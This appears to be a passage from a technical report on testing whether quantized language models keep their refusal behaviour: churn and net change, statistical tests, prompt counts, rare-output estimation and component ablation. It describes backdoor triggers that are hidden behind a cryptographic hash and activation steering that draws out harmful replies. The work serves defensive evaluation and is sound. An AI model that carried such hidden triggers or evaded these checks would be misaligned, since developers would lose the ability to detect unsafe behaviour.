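An 8-bit build shows how much the labels change when compression does almost no damage. Running the original twice is a poor substitute, because it often produces the same text at temperature zero. Kaya regenerated 100 replies from each of two models and got identical text every time. Khan and Tiwari regrouped and reordered 2,294 questions, and none of Laya's choices changed.

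Kaya's 8-bit builds, by contrast, changed 3–10% of labels, but the changes mostly cancelled out. The developer should therefore look for a net change in the 4-bit build that clearly exceeds the 8-bit build's.

An 8-bit build isn't guaranteed to be harmless, though. In *Q-resafe*, AWQ at 8 bits raised one model's rate of harmful replies almost as much as AWQ at 4 bits did. If the 8-bit and 4-bit builds differ from the original by similar amounts, the developer should first look for a difference in software or formatting.

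### Churn and net change

Researchers counted changed answers before they applied the idea to refusals. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called an answer a "flip" if it went from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. The share of flips is a form of churn. Six quantization methods changed accuracy by no more than about 2% across seven tasks, but flipped up to 13.6% of answers.

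Gains and losses nearly cancel even though models usually have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and a wrong answer can change to another wrong answer. Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers are less stable because the model's first choice leads its second by less. On the MMLU exam, Llama-2-70B's first choice was on average 76 percentage points more probable than its second when it was right, and 43 points more probable when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

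Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. Compression makes 5% of the right answers wrong, a loss of 30. It also changes 15% of the 400 wrong answers, and half of those 60 become right, a gain of 30. Accuracy stays at 60%, although 6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Perplexity can also stay the same when a model's predictions change, because a lower probability for one word can offset a higher probability for another.

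Dutta and colleagues also gave the models 80 two-part conversations and had GPT-4 score the responses. The models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals, a loss of quality that accuracy didn't show.

Singh measured churn in 1,707 published comparisons, each covering one compressed model on one task. The models had between 1.3 billion and 405 billion weights. Median churn was 12.0%, more than five times the median net change of 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test with 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

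Random changes could produce churn five times as large as the net change. If 24 of 200 answers flip and each is equally likely to get better or worse, the net change will typically be about four answers, or 2 percentage points, which is a sixth of the churn. When changes are random, the ratio also grows with the number of questions, because gains and losses cancel more completely in a larger test. High churn therefore shows that a build isn't interchangeable with the original, but it takes a net change for the worse to show that the build has become less safe.

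Cancellation is a smaller problem for plain harmful requests. If the original model refuses 98 of 100, new refusals can offset at most two lost ones. With jailbreaks that work about half the time, many more changes can cancel out.

Singh also audited claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None of the 16 eligible sources, which included research papers and model cards, had declared in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. None published the individual answers behind its claim, so outsiders couldn't measure churn. However, of the 11 claims with enough information to assess, ten were based on enough questions to satisfy Singh's formula for a 2-point margin.

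### How many prompts are enough

A build that refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test could still comply with about 1% of such requests. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300. If a build has no failures on n independent prompts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure. Ten rewordings of one request provide less evidence than ten different requests because their results aren't independent.

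The McNemar test compares two models on the same prompts. It ignores prompts where both got the same label and checks whether the remaining changes favor one direction. In one of Kaya's tests, 68 of 562 replies became harmful after quantization and 33 stopped being harmful. If each of those 101 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests. Labels changed on 101 of the 562 prompts, a churn of 18.0%, and the net increase in harmful replies was (68 − 33)/562, or 6.2 percentage points.

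Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two models are the same. Suppose 50 test prompts produce four new harmful replies and one new refusal. The McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.375, far from significant. But the rate of harmful replies has risen by 6 percentage points, and the 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 13.

An equivalence test requires positive evidence that the difference is small. The developer first sets a margin, such as 5 percentage points, and the build passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the net change lies within that margin of zero. With a forced start, Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B passed a 5-point test under the judge's labels, with an interval from −3.0 to +3.0. It failed under the smaller set of human labels, where the interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7. The estimated change was still less than 1 point,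 but the test could no longer rule out a large one.

Singh gives a formula for the number of prompts:

n = 6.18 × churn / margin²

The formula includes churn because changed labels make the net change uncertain. The number 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.842)². The first term limits the chance of wrongly passing a build to 5%, and the second is meant to give an unchanged build an 80% chance of passing. At 10% churn, a 2-point margin requires 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.02², or about 1,546 prompts. A 5-point margin requires 248.

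These numbers are too low for a full equivalence test, which has to rule out both a large fall and a large rise in refusals. With 1,546 prompts, an unchanged build has a 20% chance of failing each part and can't fail both at once, so it passes only 60% of the time. Raising the pass rate to 80% requires replacing 6.18 with 8.56. Singh's number is right for a developer who only wants to rule out a fall in refusals and tests over-refusal separately.

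| Churn | Margin | Prompts to rule out a fall | Prompts to rule out a fall and a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 773 | 1,071 |
| 5% | 5 points | 124 | 172 |
| 10% | 2 points | 1,546 | 2,141 |
| 10% | 5 points | 248 | 343 |
| 20% | 2 points | 3,092 | 4,282 |
| 20% | 5 points | 495 | 686 |

The table assumes that the true net change is zero. If the true refusal rate has fallen by 1 point, a test with a 2-point margin needs about four times as many prompts, because only 1 point of the margin remains. AdvBench has 520 instructions, so a 2-point margin will often require a larger set.

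The right margin depends on how often the original model fails. If it complies with 1% of harmful requests, a test with a 5-point margin could pass a build that complies with nearly 6%. A developer who finds that unacceptable needs a smaller margin and more test prompts.

Testing several behaviors also takes more prompts per behavior, because an unchanged build with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 33% chance of passing all five.

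### A cheap first screen

Tests of this size take time, so a quick way to pick out the riskiest builds would help. Kadadekar proposes the Refusal Template Stability Index, which measures how far a build's refusals have moved from the original's usual wording. It combines changes in how often refusals use the most common opening, how many different openings appear, how evenly refusals are spread among them, and how long refusals are. Changes that correlated more strongly with lost refusals get more weight.

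The index flagged 22 of the 45 compressed builds for direct testing, including all nine hidden dangers and another build that had lost refusals with only a slightly larger drop in quality.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kadadekar set the weights and the cutoff using the same 45 builds they were tested on. Recalculating the weights with one build left out each time gave the same result, but the cutoff and features stayed fixed, and the data still included other builds of the same model. Leaving out all the builds of one model at a time would be a harder test.

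A much simpler rule would have done almost as well. All ten dangerous builds used AWQ, GPTQ or a GGUF format with fewer than 4 bits. Testing every build in those formats would have required 23 tests, one more than the index selected. This rule also benefits from hindsight, but it requires no measurements.

The index may not save much work either, because calculating it requires replies to harmful requests, which a judge can label directly. A build could also keep its usual wording while refusing less often, so a low score isn't a good reason to skip the direct test. A high score is still a good reason to test a build more thoroughly.

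### Behaviors too rare to sample

Some failures are too rare for a few thousand replies to reveal. A model that fails once in a million requests would fail about once a day if it received a million requests a day. Ordinary sampling would need about three million replies without a failure to rule out a higher rate.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for more efficient methods. They tried to estimate how often random inputs would make each of three small transformers choose a particular next token. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, and they checked its estimates against about 4.3 billion ordinary samples.

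The more accurate approach was importance sampling, which draws the rare event more often and then gives each occurrence less weight to compensate. Suppose a phrase that triggers the output occurs in one input in a million. If the researcher draws 1,000 inputs from a distribution in which one in ten contains the phrase, about 100 will contain it. Each of these counts as 0.000001 / 0.1, or 0.00001, of an event. The estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million, which matches the original rate.

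This only works if the researcher can find inputs that cause the event. The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need such inputs. One version splits each input's final activations into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real examples produce about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate can be wrong if the two parts don't vary independently.

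*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often gives an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs, while the recombination method tends to overestimate. The paper proposes splitting the estimate into stages. If each of six stages has a probability of one in ten given the stage before, the final event has a probability of one in a million, and every stage is common enough to measure. This method was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. Recombination could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, a weighting that may suit a safety test.

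Both studies used small models and single tokens, which differ greatly from a chat model's full replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole replies. They changed a model's activations along its refusal direction so that it gave harmful replies more often, then weighted each reply by how likely the unchanged model was to write it. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary sampling needs.

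Testing only one reply per prompt can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. At temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them.

Errors by the judge could inflate that figure. If a judge wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful reply. But the judge used here flagged at least one reply from Olmo-3-7B for only 17.9% of requests. Unless it made many more mistakes on Llama's replies, false alarms explain only a small part of the 74.0%.

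In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of an unwanted output for each prompt in a small test, then used the ten highest values to predict the probability for the worst prompt, the one most likely to produce that output, in a larger set. In their model, the logarithm of the worst prompt's probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

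Tests of the forecasting method used requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When 900 prompts were used to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, although a smaller experiment with sampled replies also gave good forecasts. The small and large sets of prompts came from the same source, so the results don't show how well the method would work if users invented a new kind of jailbreak.

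*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used stages to study whole replies. The method needs only a model's replies, as few as 200 for an estimate, so it also works on models with private weights. However, the study measured overlong and repetitive replies instead of refusals, and its prompts were artificial, so the results don't estimate how often real users would see such replies.

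To check a compressed model, a developer could use Angell and colleagues' method to estimate the probability of a harmful reply to each prompt, for both the original and the compressed model. This could reveal that the compressed model is ten times more likely to comply than the original, even if both refuse every prompt at temperature zero. The method needs access to the model's activations and token probabilities, which are available for the open models that people usually compress.

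### Testing components

A researcher can also measure each component's effect on each behavior and each group of prompts or people, then rank the components by largest effect instead of average effect. Part B in the earlier example mattered only on harmful prompts, so it ranked below part A by average effect, but it ranks far above A by largest effect.

A ranking by the largest effect is also more vulnerable to noise. Testing Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads on 20 behaviors would take 23,040 measurements, and about 1,150 would appear significant at the 5% level by chance. Small groups of prompts would produce many of the most extreme values because their measurements are the noisiest. The researcher should therefore rank the heads on half of the prompts and confirm the top results on the other half.

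Heads that can replace each other must be tested together. Gong and colleagues' method requires knowing the main heads in advance. A researcher who doesn't know them can remove random groups of heads instead. If each group contains a tenth of the heads, a given pair will be together in about one group in 100, so 300 groups have a 95% chance of including it at least once. Testing every pair separately would take 662,976 experiments. But removing a tenth of the heads causes a lot of other damage, so a pair would stand out only if it had a large effect on refusal. The researcher would then have to find the pair within the group.

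Average scores can also hide gaps in a circuit, a set of components that researchers believe carries out a particular behavior. Researchers often test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how closely the remaining model matches the original on average. The two can match on 99% of prompts even if the circuit fails on every request in a rare language.

A worst-case test looks for the prompts where the circuit and the full model differ most. For refusal, a researcher would look for harmful requests that the full model refuses but the circuit alone answers, which would suggest that the circuit is missing a component. The researcher could also ablate the circuit and look for harmful requests that the model still refuses, which would suggest a backup outside the circuit.

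A search for safety failures could use the methods people use to find jailbreaks, and it would have the same weaknesses. Jones and colleagues point out that these searches can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place. A failure may also come from the unusual activations that ablation creates, so the researcher should check whether it persists with a different kind of ablation before attributing it to the missing component.

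### Triggers nobody has thought of

A developer can only write prompts for behaviors that someone has imagined. Comparing the two models on a large, varied collection of ordinary text helps a little, because it can reveal a change nobody anticipated, but only if the text contains whatever triggers the behavior. If a backdoor responds to five particular tokens in a row from a vocabulary of 50,000, a random sequence of five will match about once in 3 × 10²³ tries.

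Wu and Hilton suggest that a developer could define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible trigger some small probability, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. Their experiments only covered probabilities down to one in a billion, and that five-token match is about 300 trillion times less likely. The developer would also need a definition of "catastrophic" that covers behavior nobody has seen.

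Finding a backdoor's trigger can be impossible in practice, even if the network contains everything needed to respond to it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. A backdoor could activate only when the input's hash matches a particular value. The developer could find that value by inspecting the weights but still have no way to find a prompt that activates the backdoor.
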